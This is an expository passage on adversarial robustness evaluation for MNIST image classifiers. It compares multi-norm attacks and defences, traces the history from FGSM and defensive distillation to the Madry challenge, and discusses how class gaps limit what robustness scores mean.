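
After 100 rounds, the network trains on the result. The attack may have used all three norms during those rounds, but the last projection ensures that the final change fits within at least one norm's budget.

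Maini, Wong and Kolter used the Madry architecture and the same budgets as Tramèr and Boneh. They attacked the first 1,000 test images, with ten restarts for most attacks, and counted a digit as robust only if every attack failed.

| Classifier | Unaltered | L-infinity 0.3 | L2, budget 2 | L1, budget 10 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
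| L2 training | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| L1 training | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Binary ABS* | 99% | 77% | 39% | 82% | 39% |
| ABS* | 99% | 8% | 80% | 78% | 8% |
| MAX | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| AVG | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

The rows marked with an asterisk are not directly comparable with the others. Maini, Wong and Kolter copied them from Schott and colleagues, who used an L2 budget of 1.5 instead of 2, measured changes to 12 pixels under L0, did not test L1, and did not restart their attacks. The 82% and 78% in the L1 column are L0 scores, so they don't show better L1 robustness than MSD's 65.0%. The figures under "all attacks" are the lowest of the three in each row.

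The two ABS union figures are still upper bounds at the larger budgets. Plain ABS has at most 8% accuracy under L-infinity, where the budget is the same, and Binary ABS cannot gain accuracy when the L2 budget rises from 1.5 to 2. Both bounds are well below MSD's 58.4%, though that is also an upper bound.

MSD performs best overall because its accuracy is balanced across the norms. It is clearly ahead of MAX and AVG under both L2 and L1, and its accuracy under its weakest norm is 62.7%. AVG is slightly more accurate under L-infinity but misclassifies most digits under L1. Gradient masking again explains much of this difference. L1 PGD left AVG with 66.5% accuracy, while the Pointwise Attack left it with 45.4%. The same attacks left MSD with 70.4% and 70.7%, and its first layer had fewer threshold filters.

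MAX and AVG were also hard to train. Maini, Wong and Kolter tried many combinations of step sizes, and only 10% of the MAX networks scored above 40% in a reduced test with three gradient attacks and the Pointwise Attack, while about 40% of the MSD networks scored above 50%. They had to enlarge the L1 budget to 12 during training to get the MAX and AVG results in the table, and they stopped training MAX after four passes through the data because it was drifting towards L-infinity robustness.

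Maini et al.'s versions of MAX and AVG score 10 to 15 points below Tramèr and Boneh's, so the size of MSD's advantage is unclear. To imitate the earlier evaluation, Maini et al. retested the same MSD network with fewer attacks and no restarts. It scored 65.2%, against 52.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's best network. Maini et al. say they left out restarts because Tramèr and Boneh do not mention any, but Tramèr and Boneh's paper reports 40 restarts for PGD and SLIDE. The retest was therefore too lenient on MSD. Comparing MSD's original score of 58.4% with 52.4% is probably more accurate, though the two teams used different attacks, and with 1,000 images each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

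The retest is more useful as a warning about evaluation. The same network's score fell from 65.2% to 58.4% under stronger tests, and its accuracy under the L-infinity norm alone fell from 75.9% to 62.7%.

### What a union score leaves open

A union score gives each classifier one number and so produces a single ranking, whereas separate scores in three norms can rank classifiers differently. A high score in one norm can't make up for a collapse in another, as it could in an average. But the ranking holds only for the norms and perturbation budgets used, which are still chosen by convention.

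Leaving out one norm can greatly change a classifier's union accuracy. At Schott and colleagues' budgets, ABS has 80% accuracy under L2 and 78% under L0, so its union accuracy over those two norms is between 58% and 78%. Adding L-infinity at 0.3 cuts it to 8% at most. ABS is therefore one of the most robust classifiers if L-infinity is left out and one of the least robust if it is included, and union accuracy can't be used to decide which set of norms is right.

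The choice of budgets implicitly determines how much each norm affects the union score. That score can't exceed the accuracy in the hardest norm, so raising one budget far enough makes the others irrelevant. A budget can also be too small to have any effect. Every change with an L1 size of up to 4 has an L2 length of at most 2, so an L1 budget of 4 would add nothing to a test that already includes an L2 budget of 2. The L1 budget of 10 does add to the test.

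If the budget for one norm is too large, union accuracy also becomes a misleading measure of robustness. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the digits altered by hand show that a classifier that always agrees with people can reach a robust accuracy of only about 74%. Its union accuracy can't be higher, whatever the L1 and L2 budgets. MSD is below that limit, so real improvement is still possible at these budgets, but a future score of 90% would mean that the classifier disagrees with people on some altered digits.

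### Attacks that mix perturbation types

The union attacker picks one norm per image and stays within its budget. An attacker could also combine two norms, for example by using half the L-infinity budget and half the L2 budget on the same digit. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack. It combines a change from $\beta S_p$ with a change from $(1-\beta)S_q$, where $S_p$ and $S_q$ are the sets of changes allowed under each norm, and $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ shrink them. $\beta$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

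An attacker gains nothing by splitting the budget between two norms against a linear classifier. For example, classifier B from the comparison of norms uses 100 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each and has a margin of 2.5. An L-infinity change of 0.3 lowers its total by 3, which is enough to fool it. An L2 change of 1.5 lowers the total by only 1.5. Combining half of each change lowers it by 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, which is not enough. The effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can never exceed the larger one.

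Neural networks are not linear, but networks that classify photographs behaved roughly as this argument predicts. Tramèr and Boneh did not test mixtures of L-norm changes on MNIST, because gradient masking would have made the result meaningless. They also constructed a case where a non-linear classifier can resist the union of L1 and L-infinity changes but no classifier can resist their mixtures, so the linear result does not hold for all classifiers.

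Mixing L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts is more damaging. Tramèr and Boneh used the max strategy to train an MNIST network against L-infinity changes of 0.3 and against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. Its accuracy was 89.6% under L-infinity attacks, 85.6% under rotations and shifts, and 83.8% under their union. The affine attack lowered accuracy to 62.6%. It tried random rotations and shifts within a fraction of the full range, used the rest of the budget for an L-infinity attack, and kept the worst result. A good union score therefore does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who combines types of change.

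The trade-off between robustness to L-infinity changes and robustness to rotations is far milder on real digits than in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem. For their artificial task, they proved that the two are also nearly incompatible, with an average robust accuracy not much above 50% at best. In the same experiment, joint training on real digits reached 83.8% on the union, compared with 91.4% for the weaker of the two specialists.

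### Later methods

Several later papers report union accuracies on MNIST, and one claims to have passed 58.4% at the same three budgets. *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports 68.9% for a network with a modified form of batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance. The modified layer keeps separate statistics for unaltered digits and for digits altered under L1, L2 and L-infinity. A small additional network estimates which of the four kinds of input it has received and blends the four results accordingly.

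There are reasons to be careful with the 68.9%. The network keeps 93.2% at an L2 budget of 2, more than 20 points above the networks trained specifically for L2 by Tramèr and Boneh and by Maini, Wong and Kolter. A gain that large could be real, but it could also mean that the attacks failed to find the right direction. Liu and colleagues ran gradient-free attacks under L2 and L-infinity, and attacks aimed at the additional network, without much effect. Under L1, however, they list only PGD and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which both use gradients, and not the Pointwise Attack, which did the most damage to AVG. Their own run of MSD, on a LeNet architecture, scored only 38.9%, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Other researchers need to test the claim before it can replace 58.4%.

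Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, separate the types of perturbation more completely. Their system, PROTECTOR, first classifies the type of perturbation and then passes the image to a classifier trained against that type. An attacker could make an L1 perturbation look like an L-infinity one, so that the image goes to the wrong classifier. Tramèr and Boneh had warned that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither. Maini and colleagues argue that the attacker faces a trade-off, because a perturbation that fools the first stage is less effective against the second. They claim that PROTECTOR outperforms earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

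Certified training has also been extended to several norms. A proof in one norm may give no information about error under the union of several norms. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* reports an MNIST network whose L-infinity error was known to be exactly 4.4%, but whose union error could have been anything from 4.8% to 100%, because the proofs covered no L1 or L2 changes of the size tested.

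In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) train one network to be certifiably robust under both L2 and L-infinity. Interval bounds suit L-infinity because the permitted changes form a box. Because the permitted L2 changes do not form a box, the method finds an adversarial example inside the L2 budget, draws a very small box around it and computes interval bounds for that box. The simplest version, CURE-Max, trains on whichever norm gives the higher loss. The full version, CURE-Scratch, also pushes the network towards similar safety margins under both norms on digits it can already certify, and mixes in the part of an ordinary training update that points in a similar direction to the certified training update. Both additions adapt ideas from *RAMP* (2024), a method of adversarial training for several norms.

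These are the certified accuracies on MNIST:

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity 0.3 | L2, budget 1 | L1, budget 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| L2 only | 99.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Max | 98.7% | 91.1% | 76.2% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| CURE-Scratch | 98.0% | 89.4% | 85.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% |

(The abstract says that the method improves union robustness "to 32.0%" on MNIST. That is the gain, from 38.5% to 70.5%.)

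The 70.5% is higher than MSD's 58.4% but is not a better result, because the L2 budget is half as large and the L1 budget a fifth as large. Even at this small budget, L1 is the weakest norm for CURE-Scratch, probably because the training does not include it, and accuracy at an L1 budget of 10 could be far lower. However, 70.5% is a proven lower bound, while a better attack could still reduce MSD's 58.4%. Jiang and colleagues call their framework the first deterministic one for several norms, but in 2019 *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* had already reported networks trained to have guarantees in every norm from L1 to L-infinity, though for smaller perturbations.

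## How MNIST became a robustness benchmark

Researchers had been testing image classifiers on MNIST for about fifteen years when adversarial examples were named in 2013, so the dataset was an obvious choice for trying the first attacks and defences. The early papers differed in norm, perturbation budget and strength of attack, so the same reported percentage can mean very different things depending on when it was published.

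### The first attacks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. An exact search was too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weight to find the smallest change that worked. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack later used the same approach with a better loss.

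The paper gives the size of each change as a root-mean-square value per pixel. Multiplying by √784, or 28, turns this into an L2 length:

| Classifier | Error on unaltered test digits | Average L2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak regularisation | 7.4% | 1.7 |
| Linear, very strong regularisation | 20% | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 1.8 |

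With changes of this size, the attack fooled each classifier on every training image. The two networks with hidden layers failed at distances close to the L2 budgets of 1.5 and 2 that later became customary. The strongly regularised linear classifier failed only at distances more than twice as large, but it also misclassified a fifth of the unaltered test digits. Random noise did much less damage. Gaussian noise with an L2 length of about 2.8 caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers.

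In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the slow search with FGSM and the L2 norm with L-infinity. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If a linear classifier has weights of average size $m$ on $n$ pixels, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts its weighted sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $m = 0.05$ and $n = 784$, the shift is 9.8, whereas turning one typical pixel from black to white shifts the sum by only 0.05.

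"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies its budget of 0.25 on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate a change of up to 0.25 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1. At that budget, FGSM made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of digits and a maxout network 89.4%. Maxout networks, a type of neural network, were then among the most accurate classifiers on MNIST. On the digits it got wrong, the maxout network's average confidence was 97.6%.

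Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The resulting 82% accuracy is not comparable with the Madry model's 88% robust accuracy, because FGSM takes only one step. Madry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large perturbation budget learned to classify those images but had no robustness to PGD.

These early experiments also aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues used adversarial examples to lower a small network's test error from 1.6% to below 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to lower a larger maxout network's error from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs. Training with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel gave networks less protection than adversarial training did, and they still had 86% to 90% error under FGSM.

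The saliency-map attack introduced the L0 norm. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ran it on 30,000 digits, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of them. Successful attempts changed an average of 32 pixels, out of a maximum of about 112. Turning pixels white worked much better than turning them black, which succeeded in 64.7% of attempts. The hardest labels to target were 1 and 7.

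The same paper reports that people still read the altered digits correctly when up to 112 pixels (14.29%) had changed. The later label-change study turned one digit into another by changing a median of only 25 pixels, but it chose pixels that would draw the other digit. The saliency-map attack picks whichever pixels mislead the network, and these often look like scattered specks. Whether people still read the original digit therefore depends on where the changed pixels are, so a test with scattered specks does not establish that they will do so for every change within an L0 budget.

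### Defensive distillation and its defeat

The first defence to report a dramatic success on MNIST was defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing large networks into small ones. Their version keeps the size the same and uses a "temperature" $T$ in the last step, which turns the network's scores $Z_i$ into probabilities:

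$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives each training digit, still at that temperature. A 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
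4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The inventors of defensive distillation hoped that the softer labels would make the network respond more smoothly to small changes in its input. Distillation reduced the saliency-map attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The inventors also reported that it could reduce the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$, and attributed the improvement to this. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the defence also mitigated FGSM.

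That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified the standard saliency-map attack by shrinking the network's scores before converting them into probabilities and making two other small changes. The modified attack made the network assign the attacker's chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37. The original attack had needed 32 pixels on an unprotected network, so distillation had added almost no robustness.

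The tiny gradients came from rounding. A network trained at a temperature of 100 has to produce scores about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner found that the average sum of the absolute scores rose from 5.8 to 482. At a temperature of 1, such large scores make the probabilities extreme and the gradient rounds to zero, as it did in the photograph classifier that Croce and Hein described. If the correct digit's score is 5 higher than another's in an ordinary network, it might be 500 higher in the distilled one. The other digit's probability is then about $10^{-217}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Dividing the scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing any prediction.

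The saliency-map attack still failed when it used the scores directly, even though this avoids the rounding. It treats all ten scores alike, so it can change pixels just to raise a score from −100 to −90, which has no practical effect on the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks compare the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes. On distilled networks, these attacks found adversarial examples for every image tested under L0, L2 and L-infinity.

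The same paper compares the new attacks with older ones on an undefended MNIST network. It gives the average size of a successful change for the easiest of the nine wrong digits and for one picked at random:

| Attack | Easiest wrong digit | Random wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 8.5 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Saliency map, L0 (better version) | 17 pixels | 45 pixels |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
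| DeepFool, L2 | 2.11 | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| FGSM, L-infinity | 0.22 | 0.26 (42% success) |

The column for the easiest digit is the closest match to the untargeted attacks in modern evaluations. Its three Carlini–Wagner figures are all within the budgets that later authors adopted, which were 12 pixels for L0, 1.5 for L2 and 0.3 for L-infinity. Under L0, the older attack had to change at least twice as many pixels as the Carlini–Wagner attack, so a score based on it would have considerably overstated the network's robustness.

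Carlini and Wagner also proposed a test that needs no gradients from the defended network. The attacker builds adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassifies with high confidence, then tries them on the defended network. The distilled network misclassified many of these examples, which showed that it was still vulnerable to adversarial examples the older attacks could not find. After this, resisting the saliency-map attack or FGSM was no longer enough to make a defence credible.

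### The Madry model and its challenge

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their 2017 model with PGD, a much stronger attack than FGSM. To show how misleading a weak attack can be, they cited another team that had evaluated its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7. Robust accuracy cannot be that high, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey square.

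Mądry and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their network. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3, as long as it stayed between 0 and 1, and had to submit altered versions of all 10,000 test digits. The organisers published the training code and the architecture but kept the weights and the random seed secret. They also published a hash of the weights file so that attackers could later check that the released network was the one they had attacked.

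The leaderboard's first entries date from 28 June 2017. Attackers then had to build their examples on other networks and hope that they would transfer to the target network. In July, Florian Tramèr lowered its accuracy to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network. In September, AdvGAN, an attack that trains a second network to produce the changes, lowered accuracy to 92.76%, the best result of this phase. The best transfer attack in the original paper had lowered it to 95.4%.

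The organisers extended the deadline in September, stopped accepting transfer attacks on 15 October and had released the model's weights by 19 October. On 6 November they opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks, which closed to new submissions on 3 May 2022. The best attack on it reduced the model's accuracy to 88.00%.

This competition ranked attacks on one fixed network, the Madry model, whereas most later leaderboards rank defences. It was a demanding test because dozens of attacks that failed or only partly succeeded are better evidence of robustness than a defender's own experiments. But each entry was scored only on its own 10,000 images. Counting a digit as misclassified if any entry fooled the model on it could bring the model's accuracy below 88.00%.

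### Attacks outside the L-infinity rule

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, objected to the 0.3 rule because it excluded attacks designed for other norms, and they considered it an unrealistic restriction on an attacker. They used EAD, the elastic-net attack for L1, to build adversarial examples on three undefended networks with the same architecture as the Madry model, then tested whether these examples also fooled the Madry model.

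The table gives some of their results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 random test digits. The three sizes are averages over successful examples. Confidence is the margin by which the wrong digit must lead on the undefended networks. A larger margin makes the example more likely to transfer.

| Attack | Fooled the Madry model | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
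| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |

Sharma and Chen compared PGD and EAD examples whose perturbations had the same average L-infinity size, 0.8. The PGD digits were covered in noise, while the EAD digits looked much cleaner. They concluded that L-infinity should not be the only measure of visible change.

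That conclusion is sound, but these results are weaker evidence of a flaw in the network than the 94.5% suggests. The clean-looking pictures come from the setting that fooled the model on only 39.9% of digits, and no human raters took part. Even at that milder setting, the average change was nearly twice the later L1 budget of 10 and above both customary L2 budgets. The comparison with PGD at 0.8 also favoured EAD, since nobody had claimed that a change of 0.8 to every pixel was small. However, the attack had no access to the Madry model's gradients, and an attack aimed directly at the model should do better. Schott and colleagues confirmed this a year later by fooling it on half the digits with changes to only four pixels.

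Sharma and Chen also tried to train the model at larger budgets and concluded that 0.3 was the most it could handle. At 0.4, its accuracy was 11.35% with or without an attack. Exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are 1s, so the model was almost certainly labelling every image a 1. This was a failure of training rather than a limit on what a network can learn, since Tramèr and colleagues later trained a network at 0.4 that kept 90% accuracy under attacks of that size.

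### The claim that MNIST was nearly solved

Mądry and colleagues came close to calling MNIST solved. They described their MNIST networks as "very robust" and wrote that their findings suggested "secure neural networks are within reach". They also reported significant resistance to L2 changes. Their claims about CIFAR-10 were more modest, and they acknowledged that finding better measures of visual similarity than L-infinity was important future work.

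The L-infinity result has held up well. Four years of public attacks lowered accuracy only from the paper's 89.3% to 88.00%. Later objections mostly concerned what this result meant for robustness in general. In 2018, Schott and colleagues argued that no neural network was yet robust on MNIST, citing the Madry model's failures under L0 and L2, and called their own classifier a step towards one that was. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh found that gradient masking had hidden the model's weakness under L2, and in 2020 Croce and Hein's attack exposed more of that weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 objected that robust classifiers had become too insensitive to changes that turn one digit into another.

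Both criticisms can apply to the same network, which can be too insensitive to large coordinated changes within its L-infinity budget and too sensitive to a few bright pixels outside it. A higher score at 0.3 fixes neither problem and can make the insensitivity worse.

### The move to photographs

This research included photographs from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Photographs needed far smaller changes than MNIST digits. When the target was the easiest wrong label, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack needed an average change of 0.13 on MNIST and 0.0092 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack needed only 0.004, an invisible change of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

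Photographs also left more room for improvement. In the same paper that reported 89.3% adversarial accuracy on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 87.3% on unaltered images. They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and released a second challenge for that dataset. A new defence could improve on 45.8% by a wide margin, while a gain on MNIST was likely to be a point or two, at a budget already in dispute.

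RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, reflects this change. It ranks defences for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, but not MNIST. Its main norm is L-infinity, with a separate L2 ranking for CIFAR-10. Other rankings measure resistance to ordinary image damage such as blur, and no ranking covers L0 or L1. RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, so their scores are comparable, which is not usually true of MNIST scores from different papers. For most claims on MNIST, a reader has to check the attacks in the paper itself.

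### Where researchers still use MNIST

Verification is one of the main remaining uses of MNIST, because the computation needed for proofs grows quickly with network size. Several certification papers from 2025 and 2026 still report MNIST results. MNIST also still appears in broad comparisons of norms, such as the one by Scionis and colleagues, which ranks MNIST classifiers alongside those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

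Small networks on MNIST take little compute to train, so researchers can train many of them to study how training changes a network. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 networks on only 1,000 digits. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 had adversarial training, one for each combination of three single-step attacks, five attack budgets and three random seeds. For each network, they measured how far an attack moved a digit's internal representation, relative to the usual distance between digits in that network. They report that this measure and robust accuracy can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

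Much of that disagreement comes from the attacks. One was FGSM, which changes every pixel by the full budget. Another, which the paper calls the L-infinity attack, scales the gradient so that only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full budget and the others change less. Both attacks stay within the same L-infinity limit, but at one budget FGSM lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23 points and the scaled attack lowered it by only 5.5. Networks trained and tested with the weaker attack therefore looked the most robust.

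Under FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy and movement give the same ranking:

| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |
| Scaled L-infinity attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |

Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that their tests differ in difficulty because each defence is tested against its own attack. They also list the small networks and single-step attacks as limitations, and plan to repeat the work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where they say "robustness claims carry practical weight".

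Other researchers have moved to datasets that keep MNIST's format. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use QMNIST, the reconstruction described in *Cold Case*, along with FashionMNIST (greyscale images of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They also test two sets of colour images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. A kernel machine classifies an image $x$ by comparing it with the training images $x_i$:

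$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures similarity and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. The paper reports that kernel machines lose accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the budget grows. The difference reached 40 points in some tests with all ten classes and 70 points in some tests with two.

The researchers also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from a classifier's scores on nearby images. Gradient estimates of this kind failed on the Madry model under L2, so an attack that uses only predicted labels would be a useful further check.

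Perturbation budgets have changed along with the datasets. In one comparison on FashionMNIST, Yadav and colleagues trained their robust networks at 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 allows changes almost ten times as large, even though FashionMNIST images have the same size and pixel scale as MNIST digits.

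## What results on MNIST say about other data

A robustness score on MNIST depends on the images as well as the classifier. Some features of the digits make high scores easier to reach than they are on photographs, and some cause failures that are much milder on photographs.

### Features of the digits that affect a score

MNIST pixels are nearly binary, which makes most L-infinity changes easy to undo. According to Schott and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) observed that rounding the pixels gives about the same L-infinity robustness as the Madry model. Schott and colleagues' own rounding network did worse.

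*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, a 2019 paper, tests the effect of pixel values by comparing ordinary MNIST with a version rounded to black and white and with several smoothed versions. It does something similar with CIFAR-10. For each version, it measures the gap between each class and the others as the average of the smallest 10% of L2 distances between their images. Rounding widened these gaps considerably, and heavier smoothing narrowed them slightly. Robust accuracy mostly rose and fell with the gaps, except that ordinary MNIST was slightly more robust than one smoothed version with wider gaps. The digits are the same in every version, so a robustness score on MNIST partly measures how the pixel values are distributed.

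MNIST's black background limits an L-infinity attacker and also affects tests with rotated images. Rotating a photograph leaves empty corners, which the software fills with black. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a classifier for CIFAR-10 could recognise a rotation attack from these black pixels. On MNIST the filled corners look like the rest of the background, so they don't reveal the rotation.

MNIST digits are centred, so the test set doesn't measure how well a classifier handles shifted ones. Tramèr and Boneh tried all combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels on a network with 99.4% ordinary accuracy. For every test digit, at least one combination changed the network's label. Training against L-infinity attacks barely helped. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept just 5.9% accuracy in the same test, so centring is not the only cause. An L-infinity score doesn't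 reveal the problem on either dataset.

MNIST images are also small, with 784 values each, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Small inputs allow small networks, which take less computation to train, attack and verify. Mądry and colleagues needed only two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer for MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 they used a much deeper network and made its layers ten times wider.

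### Gaps between the classes

If an attacker can turn a 3 and an 8 into the same image, no classifier can be robust on both. This is possible whenever the distance between them is at most twice the attacker's budget, because the attacker can move each image halfway to the other. A classifier can therefore be robust on every image only if the budget is less than half the distance between the closest two images of different classes.

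Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured this distance under L-infinity for four training sets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The table also gives half the distance and the share of it that the usual budget takes up. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual budget | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
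| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 30% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 67% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 6% |

(For SVHN, Yang and colleagues first removed three images, because duplicates with different labels would have reduced the distance to zero.)

The gap on MNIST is three and a half times as wide as on CIFAR-10, but the usual budget is almost ten times as large, so CIFAR-10 has more room relative to its budget. MNIST appears to have more room in Yang and colleagues' table because the table uses a budget of 0.1 for MNIST. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses 0.3 and describes half the gap as much greater than the budget for all commonly used datasets, which is true of CIFAR-10 but hardly of MNIST.

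The other norms show the same pattern. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the smallest distances between classes for 10,000 images from each dataset:

| Dataset | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 2.00 | 24.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.77 |

On MNIST, half the distance between the closest images of different digits is 1.52 under L2 and 9.58 under L1. The usual budgets of 2 for L2 and 10 for L1 are larger, so an attacker could turn at least one pair of different digits into the same image. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 is only 28% of half the smallest distance between classes, and an L1 budget of 12 is only 18%. These distances are probably larger than those in the full datasets, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a close pair. Under L-infinity,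 for example, the smallest distance on MNIST is 0.88 among 10,000 images but 0.737 among all 60,000 training images.

Yang and colleagues prove that wide gaps leave room for a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let $X_i$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$, and suppose that any two classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

assigns each image to the nearest class. An image of class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. After a change of size $\varepsilon$, it is at most $\varepsilon$ from its own class and at least $2r-\varepsilon$ from the others, so the label stays correct for every $\varepsilon$ below $r$.

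For the MNIST training set, $r$ is 0.369. A program that stored all 60,000 training digits and looked up the nearest one under L-infinity would therefore classify each of them correctly after any perturbation of up to 0.3. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* shows that a special type of two-layer network can do the same, with one hidden unit for each stored image.

A nearest-neighbour classifier may do much worse on new digits than on the ones it has stored. A new digit is already some distance from the nearest stored digit of its own class, so a smaller change can be enough to get it misclassified. Schott and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour classifier that got 96.9% of unaltered test digits right, but only 22% under attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between known images do not guarantee robustness on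 the whole distribution.

Class overlap does not explain the limited robustness of existing defences on CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) calculates the smallest error that any classifier must make under L-infinity attacks, based on how many images of one class an attacker could make identical to images of another. This minimum error stays near zero on MNIST for perturbations below 0.5, and at zero on CIFAR-10 up to about 0.2. Adversarial training worked on MNIST up to 0.4, close to the 0.5 limit, but existing CIFAR-10 defences had shown robustness only up to 0.1. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, also describes calculated minimum errors for both datasets that are lower than the errors of the best defences.

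Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to current training methods, which produce networks that either are not smooth enough around the data or perform much better on training images than on new ones. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets.

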